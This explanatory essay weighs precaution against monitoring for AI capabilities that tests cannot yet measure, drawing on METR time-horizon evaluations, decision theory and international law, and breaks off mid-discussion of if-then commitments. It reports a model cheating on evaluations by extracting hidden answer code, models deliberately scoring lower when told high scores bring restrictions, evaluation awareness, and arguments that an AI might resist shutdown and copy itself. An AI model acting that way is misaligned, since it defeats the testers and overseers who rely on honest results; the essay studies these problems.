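# Governing AI capabilities that cannot yet be measured: precaution versus monitoring

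## What it means for an AI capability to be unmeasured

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system's capabilities as the tasks it can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. Governments and AI developers now write rules that depend on capabilities. For example, a company may promise to tighten its security once a model can meaningfully help an amateur make a biological weapon. Such a rule needs a test for the capability, but sometimes no test exists, or the test's own makers do not trust its result. An unmeasured capability is one whose presence or level no available test can establish. People who agree that such capabilities matter disagree about what to do until they can be measured. Some would hold AI development back until developers show that it is safe, and others would track the evidence and act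 once it points to a danger.

A case from June 2026 shows the difficulty. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI was preparing to release. This horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one instance, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. When METR counted these attempts as failures, its usual practice, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval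 of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, at which the company is to halt further development until its safeguards meet a stated standard. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of that level, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the model below even the lower "High" level for self-improvement. Both judgements may well be right, but the instrument METR had built for questions like this one contributed very little to them. OpenAI also had the right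 to review and approve METR's post, although METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

### The time horizon and its ceiling

METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For most tasks in the test suite, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, *t*. It then runs the AI model on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

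$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than *h*.

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure the difficulty of a task, not how long the model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The measure also covers only one sort of work, since the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have answers that a program can check. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR reported horizons 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

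The curve can be fitted precisely only if the model fails some of the tasks. If a model solves nearly everything in the suite, an *h* of 20 hours fits the data about as well as an *h* of 200, because there are too few tasks at those lengths to tell the two apart. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but only five take 16 hours or more. By May this was no longer enough. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gained a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimates of how long the longest tasks take people are also uncertain. In March METR estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything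 from no cut to a 60% cut.

METR has since run a new round of evaluations and published the results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite now has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a figure from The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On the open-ended tasks, however, METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

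Critics also dispute whether the horizon tracks anything that matters outside the suite. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of the chart with OpenAI's data on its own internal work and finds that, at 80% success, real task lengths grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more fundamentally that AI capability has no interval scale like degrees Celsius, so nobody can say that one improvement was twice the size of another. This is a bigger problem for claims about the speed of progress than for thresholds. A threshold needs only an ordering and somebody able to say where on it the danger starts, though the latter is harder to get.

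### Four ways to lack a measurement

GPT-5.6 Sol's evaluation had two distinct problems at once. The cheating distorted the result, and one way of scoring it gave a value above the top of the scale. There are two other problems of this kind.

Sometimes a capability is well understood, but the test's range is too small to measure it fully. For example, METR could place Claude Mythos Preview at the top of its scale but could not reliably say how far beyond it the model was. Adding longer tasks solves the problem until models outgrow those too. It is also expensive, because someone has to complete a week-long task to establish that it takes a week.

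In other cases, a test exists and models score within the range it can measure, but it still cannot rule the ability out. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their testing had not ruled out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. A model may fail a question under one prompt and answer it under another. A full test might require someone to carry out dangerous parts of the work. It is also unclear how much a lack of materials, rather than a lack of knowledge, still holds novices back. Statistics can bound how often a model would succeed on tasks like those in the test, but not on other kinds of tasks.

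A capability can remain unmeasured even when there is a numerical estimate of it. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where help from its own AI doubles the pace of its research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The threshold of a doubling falls within METR's range. Anthropic had said in August that its models were below the threshold, but Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted much of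 the evidence that METR found most convincing.

A measurement is distorted when the test returns a clear result, but that result depends on how the testers ran it or on what the model did during it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when it ran inside a "Provider Adapter" harness, a layer of software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 62.7% in the benchmark's neutral harness. Both scores are valid, so a rule that names a score without specifying the harness leaves open which one counts. The model's behaviour can also raise or lower a score. Cheating inflates it, while in some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2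 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs than in GPT-6 Astra of "evaluation awareness", the model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use.

Finally, no test exists for abilities that nobody has thought of. Examples can be identified only in hindsight, and even those are imperfect. Bengio and colleagues cite the sharp jump in language models' ability to add large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Addition was a familiar task, and people had overlooked only the method of prompting, but a test without that prompt would still have missed the ability. The report calls dangers that testers are not yet considering "unknown unknowns" and warns that testing before release cannot anticipate every way in which a model may fail.

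### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists use three terms for different degrees of ignorance. Under *risk*, the parties to a decision know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but have no reliable way to assign probabilities to them. Under *deep uncertainty*, they do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or their value.

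An ability beyond the instrument's range comes closest to risk in the sense that forecasters can assign odds to it. They can extend the trend, estimate the odds that a model can handle tasks of 20 hours versus 200, and check their forecasts when longer tasks become available. Those odds are only as reliable as the trend, which has changed. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months, roughly twice the figure Faisal relays for November 2026.

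When a test cannot rule out an ability, the situation is usually best described as uncertainty. Experts know that the model either gives a novice real help with a weapon or does not, but they lack the data to determine the probability of either outcome.

Distorted results are also a case of uncertainty, though they are easy to mistake for risk because they come with confidence intervals. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol under its standard scoring was 5 to 40 hours, and the other two estimates, 71 hours and more than 270, lie outside it. The interval accounts for chance variation in the data under one scoring rule, but not for the choice of rule. If testers also suspect that a model is hiding what it can do, they may no longer agree even on which outcomes to consider, and the uncertainty becomes deep.

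The uncertainty about abilities that nobody has thought of is deep from the start, because there is no list of outcomes to which anyone could assign probabilities. Bengio and colleagues use similar language about the field as a whole. They call the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain", describe futures for 2030 that range from a plateau to dramatic acceleration, and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

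### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers still have to make decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* calls their position the "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or even harmful, and such measures can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which has an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations and makes no policy recommendations.

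Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things about their systems that outsiders do not. Better science would not remove the second cause. Competition between companies and slow institutions make matters worse, and would do so even if the evidence were good.

The report is itself an example. It draws on evidence published before December 2025 and gives the best systems a 50% success rate on software tasks that take just over two hours. By June 2026, the lowest of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than five times as long. The report's chair and lead writers had anticipated this problem. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had started to issue updates between editions.

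This framing of the dilemma assumes that waiting will produce better evidence, which is true for some unmeasured capabilities but doubtful for others. A year of work will produce longer test tasks and may produce better studies of what novices can do with a model's help. It may not fix a distorted test, and could leave testers worse off. METR writes that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults than GPT-5.6 Sol, since the model might have learned to evade detection. The first evidence of an ability nobody has thought of may be an incident.

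Until a capability can be measured, either the developer or the regulator has to carry the burden of proof. After an inconclusive test, the developer can release the model only if the burden is on the regulator.

Advocates of precaution would restrict development until the developer has shown that it is safe. Advocates of monitoring would track capability trends and intervene when the evidence justifies it. Monitoring depends on a supply of such evidence, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) urges policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that generates it. A third group doubts that anyone can settle the probabilities in time and looks for policies that would do tolerably well in many different futures. Others would tie limits to something regulators can already measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, or its perplexity,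 a score for how well it predicts the next piece of text.

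## The case for precaution: restrict until safety is shown

The demand that developers show safety first originated in environmental and health regulation, where officials often ignored early warnings because nobody had yet proved a causal link. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where it was often too late to prevent severe damage by the time scientists had established the link to lung disease. The precautionary principle that grew out of such cases is a family of rules. All hold that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm, but they differ greatly in what they require.

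### Rio, Wingspread and the burden of proof

Governments adopted one of the most influential versions of the precautionary principle as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. They may still decline to act because a measure costs too much or would not work.

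The Wingspread statement is more demanding. A group of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators agreed on it in January 1998 at a meeting convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), whose *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the full text. The statement says people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established how the activity causes the harm. The proponent of the activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the precautions need not be cost-effective. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) combines the Rio and Wingspread texts by repeating Rio's sentence without the word "cost-effective" and calling for proponents to prove that their activity is harmless.

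Any version of the precautionary principle has three adjustable parts, which the philosopher Steel calls the "tripod" in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*: the threat that triggers it, the evidence required, and the measure demanded. One version bans any activity that might cause irreversible harm. Another requires a substitute for the activity, where one is feasible, once there is some scientific evidence of such harm. People who say they are for or against "the" precautionary principle in AI may therefore have different rules in mind.

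Reversing the burden of proof means that a technology's proponents must show safety to some stated standard, where previously its opponents had to show harm to some stated standard. Critics often read this as a demand for absolute certainty, which no technology could meet, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that reading a misconception. The reversal also gives companies a reason to study their own products. A company whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to look for evidence of harm.

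Drug regulation already works roughly this way. American regulators require laboratory and supervised human tests before approval, with the burden of proof on the developer, according to *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank critical of precautionary rules for AI. A drug company can meet that burden by running a trial, but the developer of an AI model with an unmeasured capability has no equivalent trial to run. A law that demanded proof of harmlessness would keep such a model off the market until somebody invented a test, and perhaps permanently. Much therefore depends on the standard of proof and on what evidence other than a capability test could meet it. A developer might, for example, show that its safeguards would hold even if the model had the capability.

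### Does the principle forbid itself?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he means a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Regulation carries risks too, so the rule forbids both regulating and not regulating. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics programme, applies this to AI, arguing that restricting it also threatens health because it has sped up vaccine development and the modelling of protein folding. Weak versions avoid the contradiction, but Sunstein considers them trivial because nobody demands complete certainty before acting.

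Steel calls this the dilemma objection. He answers the charge of triviality by treating the weak claim, that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction, as a constraint on which decision rules a government may use. It excludes any rule that leaves the government unable to decide when the science is uncertain. Cost-benefit analysis may be excluded where nobody can supply the probabilities it needs. The weak claim would also apply to if-then commitments, in which an AI developer promises in advance to take a stated measure if a stated capability is found. If no test can find the capability, the developer never has to act, however plausible the danger. The weak claim is enough to condemn that arrangement, and it is not trivial, because several developers have relied on something similar.

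The charge of incoherence is harder to answer, and Steel rejects several popular replies to it. Some defenders would apply the principle only to threats that pass a fixed threshold of evidence, but the harms of a precaution can also pass that threshold, which leaves the contradiction in place. Others would consider only the danger that prompted the precaution. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics as a precaution would then consider infection but not the spread of resistant bacteria, and Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm.

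His own reply is that precautions must be proportional to the threat, and he divides proportionality into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

Suppose a government adopts the rule "halt any activity that could plausibly do serious harm to human health" and therefore halts the development of advanced AI. The halt delays new medicines, which could also plausibly do serious harm, so the rule recommends against the halt too. If the rule instead covers only activities that could plausibly cause human extinction, delayed medicines do not trigger it. The halt is then consistent with the rule unless halting could itself plausibly lead to extinction, for instance through a war between nuclear powers over enforcement.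 Steel's test therefore allows a strong precautionary rule for AI only if the rule is limited to the worst outcomes. It gives much less support to restricting AI because of job losses or biased decisions. Even for extinction, efficiency favours the least burdensome measure that would work, so an advocate of a general halt has to explain why a narrower one would not work.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

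Even when a precautionary rule is consistent, its advocates still have to explain why a government should give the worst case so much weight. Many have turned to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. To use it, a decision-maker doesn't need probabilities, only knowledge of the possible outcomes and a ranking of them from best to worst.

As a general rule it is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example, in which higher numbers are better:

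| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Alternative 2 | 15 | 5 |

A follower of maximin picks Alternative 1 because its worst result is 6, while the worst result of Alternative 2 is 5. This choice gives up the chance of 15 to avoid a worst result one point lower. It would look absurd if Scenario 1 had a probability of 99%, since the expected values would be 6.99 for Alternative 1 and 14.9 for Alternative 2.

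The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts this and asks when maximin is reasonable. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he builds on criteria from John Rawls's theory of justice. The resulting argument for restricting AI, with his conditions as premises, is as follows:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes of developing much more capable AI.
2. People care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that restriction guarantees.
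3. Unrestricted development could have an outcome that nobody can accept.
4. That outcome is realistic, so it is a credible threat and more than a logical possibility.
5. Therefore governments should choose the option with the least bad worst case and restrict development.

The premise that the probabilities are unknown has a lot in its favour, because experts agree so little about where AI is heading. Surveys of their opinions are a poor substitute for a record of how often something happens. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but it also reports that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim to know that it is likely.

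Some critics answer that a decision-maker without probabilities can treat the outcomes as equally likely and maximise expected value. In the cases that meet Gardiner's conditions, this gives the same advice as maximin, so maximin adds nothing. Defenders reply that the equal odds are made up and make the situation look more controlled than it is. A worse problem is that both methods need a list of possible outcomes, so neither can be applied to capabilities nobody has thought of. Advocates can partly avoid this by treating human extinction as the worst outcome, whatever capability might cause it, but they then have to show that some unforeseen capability could plausibly do so.

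People disagree about whether extinction from AI is a realistic risk, though few dispute that it would be unacceptable. When California considered a bill on advanced AI models in 2024, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that it would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. The governor vetoed the bill. Druzin and colleagues argue that the alarm of many leading researchers is enough reason to consider the threat serious. They also argue that an AI system pursuing a goal might resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal while off, and that it might copy itself across the internet. People might get only one chance to prevent a loss of control, they add, because they could not correct the mistake afterwards.

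The philosopher David Resnik, who defends a milder version of the principle, separates plausibility from probability. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, for example because it fits what is known or resembles something that has happened before. By that standard, the argument about resisting shutdown counts for more than the number of worried researchers, because it describes a mechanism that others can examine and test. It does not establish that any real system will be able to carry out that mechanism.

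### How much restriction would give up

The premise that people care little about further gains is the weakest when applied to AI. Sunstein accepts that people sometimes cannot assign probabilities to outcomes and that AI may be such a case. But he warns that eliminating the worst case causes serious problems if it imposes high risks and costs, eliminates large benefits or "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. AI's supporters expect such miracles, including cures for major diseases, and a patient who will die without a new treatment cares a great deal about further gains.

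Advocates can answer that some outcomes are so bad that no gain makes up for them. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads Gardiner's condition to mean that the potential gains, though they may be large, do not belong on the same scale as the catastrophe. This reading protects the premise, but if no benefit can ever outweigh a plausible chance of extinction, the size of that chance and the size of the benefit both stop mattering. A government would have to accept any sacrifice short of extinction to remove a barely plausible threat.

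Another answer is that a restriction delays the benefits rather than destroying them. If developers can show safety in ten years, society loses ten years of benefits, and people who would have been saved in that time die. That loss is limited only if the restriction can be lifted. For an unmeasured capability, lifting it requires a test or other proof of safety that does not yet exist, so a ban meant to be temporary could last indefinitely.

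Advocates can also narrow the restriction to AI systems more capable than those people already have, so that people give up only the added benefits. This is a better reply than either of the others because it reduces what people lose if the restriction proves mistaken, and it fits Steel's demand for efficiency. It doesn't remove the problem, because supporters of AI expect the largest benefits from the most capable systems, which are the ones advocates most want to stop.

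The case for precaution also depends on who gains and who bears the risk. The philosopher Simon Caney argues for strict precaution on climate change partly because the benefits of continuing to emit greenhouse gases go mostly to those who create the risk, while others suffer the harm. The argument partly applies to AI. A handful of companies choose how fast to develop it and collect much of the income, while everyone would bear the harm of a catastrophe. But cures developed with AI would also reach people who had no say in how fast it was developed.

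In Steel's summary, Gardiner's conditions also require the precaution to assure that catastrophe will be avoided and to have minimal costs. A restriction on AI in one country assures very little if developers elsewhere continue. Druzin and colleagues point out that AI is code that anyone with enough computing power can run, and that the barriers to obtaining it are falling. They offer this as a reason to take the danger seriously, but it is equally a reason to doubt that governments could guarantee the minimum outcome on which maximin depends.

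Steel objects more generally that Gardiner's rule addresses an easy decision. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent catastrophe, many rules that usually disagree with maximin also recommend it. This gives no guidance about precautions that require large sacrifices and might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also rejects Gardiner's search for one central rule and argues that a collection of practices from navigation better matches people's intuitions about precaution. Gardiner could accept much of this for AI, where supporters and opponents of restriction disagree largely about whether his conditions hold. On the evidence above, the conditions on benefits and guaranteed safety do not clearly hold.

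### Giving bad outcomes more weight

A government can take the worst case seriously without ignoring everything else. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a rule under which worse outcomes get extra weight while better ones still count. Ordinary expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. For a choice with one bad and one good outcome, Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is

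$$\text{REU} = u_{\text{bad}} + r(p)\,(u_{\text{good}} - u_{\text{bad}})$$

where *u* is the value of an outcome, *p* is the probability of the good one, and *r* expresses the decision-maker's attitude to risk. If *r(p)* equals *p*, the rule is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use *r(p)* = *p*², which shrinks the influence of the good outcome.

Buchak illustrates this with a choice of career. Law school gives a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school gives a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0 in both cases. Ordinary expected utility slightly favours music, which has an expected value of 1, over law, which has 0.99. For the cautious person, the value of music falls to 0.1, while the value of law falls only to 0.98.

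The same arithmetic shows roughly what the rule would mean for AI. Let extinction be worth 0 and a safe future with restricted AI be worth 1, and suppose that unrestricted development has a 10% chance of ending in extinction. Under ordinary expected utility, development is worth the risk if its good outcome is worth more than 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. With *r(p)* = *p*², the good outcome has to be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.23. The required gain over the restricted future roughly doubles, from 11% to 23%. A 23% gain is large, because the restricted future includes everything humanity would do without advanced AI. Still, someone who believed advanced AI would double the value of the future would proceed under either rule. Even a fairly cautious attitude rules out development only if the benefits are limited.

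Buchak favors more caution in decisions that affect other people than in private ones. In her view, a government that does not know how people feel about risk should assume that they give worse outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. Risk aversion makes the most difference in a one-off choice whose possible outcomes differ greatly, because repeated gambles tend to even out. Advocates of restriction describe AI as this kind of choice. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) also bases the precautionary principle on risk aversion, and argues that this is a better foundation than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

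Buchak's rule handles benefits better than maximin does, but unlike maximin, it requires probabilities. In the example, the cautious decision-maker would require a gain of only about 2% if the chance of extinction were 1%, but 300% if it were 50%. A government that cannot say which of these is nearer the true chance cannot use the formula to make its decision, though it can use it to see what the decision depends on.

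### Who wants restriction, and of what

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially every cognitive task. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports development. Signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

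The statement resembles Wingspread more than Rio. It places the burden of proof on those who want to build the technology and sets a high standard for meeting it, since one well-argued safety case would not amount to a scientific consensus. Its requirement of public support resembles Wingspread's demand for an open and democratic process. Unlike Wingspread, it applies to only one kind of AI, which makes it easier to defend against Sunstein's criticism. It does not define when an ordinary research project becomes an attempt to build superintelligence. Nobody can yet measure how close a system is to superintelligence, so a regulator would need some other way to tell what the ban covers.

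The following month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, proposed a detailed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. They would not have to judge what a new model can do, because the limits apply to computing power. People would keep access to today's AI applications.

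MIRI's plan addresses two weaknesses in the maximin argument. It keeps existing AI applications, so people give up less, and it includes international verification, so the promised safety depends less on one country's restraint. MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and that advances in AI could make it less effective. Banning some lines of research would also require officials to decide which ideas scientists may pursue, a drawback that limiting hardware does not have.

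The Future of Life Institute had already made a much smaller request in March 2023, when its open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, but no pause followed.

### Whether international law already requires action

Druzin and colleagues argue that existing international law already obliges governments to regulate AI's threat to human existence. They derive this duty by combining the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, with the right to life in human rights law. They compare the situation to that of small island states in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when the science was less settled. Vanuatu's ambassador told the other delegations that his side could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

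Several courts have treated precaution as more than optional. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked it to the duty of due diligence that states owe when they sponsor activities on the deep seabed, which applies where scientific evidence is insufficient but there are plausible indications of risk. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights invoked the principle when it found that Romania had failed to seriously evaluate an industrial hazard and inform the public. European Union courts have required authorities to act once they know of serious scientific claims that a new product may endanger health.

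Other authorities question whether these cases establish a general rule. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that, in general international law, precaution applies only to the environment. The Rio Declaration's wording concerns environmental degradation, so extending it to AI requires arguing that precaution exists to protect human life and health from threats of any source. Druzin and colleagues make that argument, but they accept that the exact obligations remain unclear and that reversing the burden of proof has not yet received enough international support.

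Even if the duty exists, the cases support less than MIRI or the signatories of the 2025 statement want. The courts mostly required states to assess risks, inform people, take appropriate measures and cooperate. In the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, for example, the tribunal ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant and devise ways to deal with them. A government could meet such duties by requiring AI companies to share test results, without halting development.

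The European Union's AI Act is also an uncertain example of precaution. AEI traces the Act to the precautionary principle, objects that such rules suit general-purpose language models badly, and would regulate specific applications instead. Amodio argues in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* that the same law contains too little precaution. On Amodio's account, European courts treat precaution as a general principle, but digital policy applies it unevenly, and the Act's risk categories and conformity checks assume that regulators can know and control risks that may be unpredictable. This objection matters for unmeasured capabilities because a conformity check can establish that a company followed a procedure even when nobody can establish what its model can do.

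### Two kinds of mistake

Critics of precaution sometimes propose an "innovation principle", under which regulators must consider how a rule would affect innovation. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) argues that weak versions of the two principles are compatible. Both require a regulator to consider the full consequences of two possible mistakes. A type I error, or false alarm, is blocking a technology that would have been safe. A type II error, or missed danger, is allowing one that turns out to be harmful. Ordinary science guards mainly against false alarms, because a false claim can mislead later research, but a regulator may reasonably put more weight on missed dangers.

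In its simplest form the comparison needs three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is harmful, *C*<sub>I</sub> the cost of wrongly blocking it, and *C*<sub>II</sub> the cost of wrongly allowing it. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

$$\frac{C_{\text{I}}}{C_{\text{II}}} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the probability of harm is 1%, blocking a technology is the better choice only if wrongly allowing it would cause more than 99 times as much loss as wrongly blocking it. An extinction-level harm might well exceed that ratio, while an ordinary product defect would not. Kaivanto's model adds imperfect evidence and a third option. The regulator should stop the technology when the loss from wrongly blocking it is small relative to the loss from wrongly allowing it, and let it proceed when the loss from wrongly blocking it is relatively large. In between, the best policy is to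 wait and monitor, for example by allowing trials of limited size and duration in a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can test a product under supervision before wider release.

The result removes some of the apparent conflict between precaution and innovation, since people who hold either principle in its weak form can use the same calculation. They may still reach opposite conclusions because they estimate the losses differently. If tests cannot detect a capability, the regulator learns almost nothing from the results, and waiting for more of them does not help. A sandbox limits the damage only if the harm stays inside it. Waiting is worthwhile when better evidence arrives before the harm does, so the middle option depends on lead time, the period between the first detectable sign of a capability and when it can do serious harm.

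## The case for monitoring: watch the trends and act on evidence

Advocates of monitoring would leave AI development largely unrestricted until the evidence pointed to a danger. Ideally, everyone would agree beforehand on what evidence counts. They argue that rules written before anyone understands a capability are likely to target the wrong thing, and that measurement improves when people invest in it.

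### Why early rules may miss

Some people fear that an AI model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A government that wants to act early might restrict what models may say about biology, but an attacker needs more than knowledge. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky notes that strict enough controls on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis could make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. In that case, screening orders for synthetic DNA would do more good than restricting models, and would also stop attackers who never use AI. Officials are unlikely to know which obstacle matters most until someone has studied how people would use a model.

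An early rule can also rely on the wrong indicator. According to METR, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's success rate, even though price seems a reasonable guide to difficulty. Price would therefore have been a poor basis for a law about what models can do. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards people were then working on could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

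The evidence that measurement improves with investment is mixed. When METR added longer tasks to its suite in January 2026, the upper bound of its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another measure METR has developed, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible, where each 1% gain in speed took human contributors about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure records how much a model improved the result, so it is less likely than a pass-or-fail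 test to run out of range, though METR considers the figure for human costs very uncertain.

The gain in precision did not last. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound was again more than five times the estimate. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in AI progress was real or a statistical artefact. In November, even with a new suite of longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues described the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure, so METR has to keep investing to stop its measurements from getting worse.

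Advocates can reply that this is a reason to spend more on measurement. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that better tests would let policymakers decide faster and with more confidence. If so, that spending also shortens the delay before governments act.

### From indicator to response

Monitoring protects people only if evidence leads to action. Karnofsky's model for this is the if-then commitment, which works in four steps. A company can adopt it voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it.

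Testers need an *indicator*, something they can observe that changes as a model gets closer to a dangerous capability. For biological weapons, the ideal indicator would come from an experiment in which people with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, try to make and release a weapon. One group would have the model's help and the other would not. Nobody can run this experiment safely. Testers could give the two groups similar laboratory tasks with a pathogen that does not spread between people, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests are much simpler, such as biology questions that are easier than advising on a weapon. A model that does badly on them probably could not advise on a weapon, but doing well does not show that it could.

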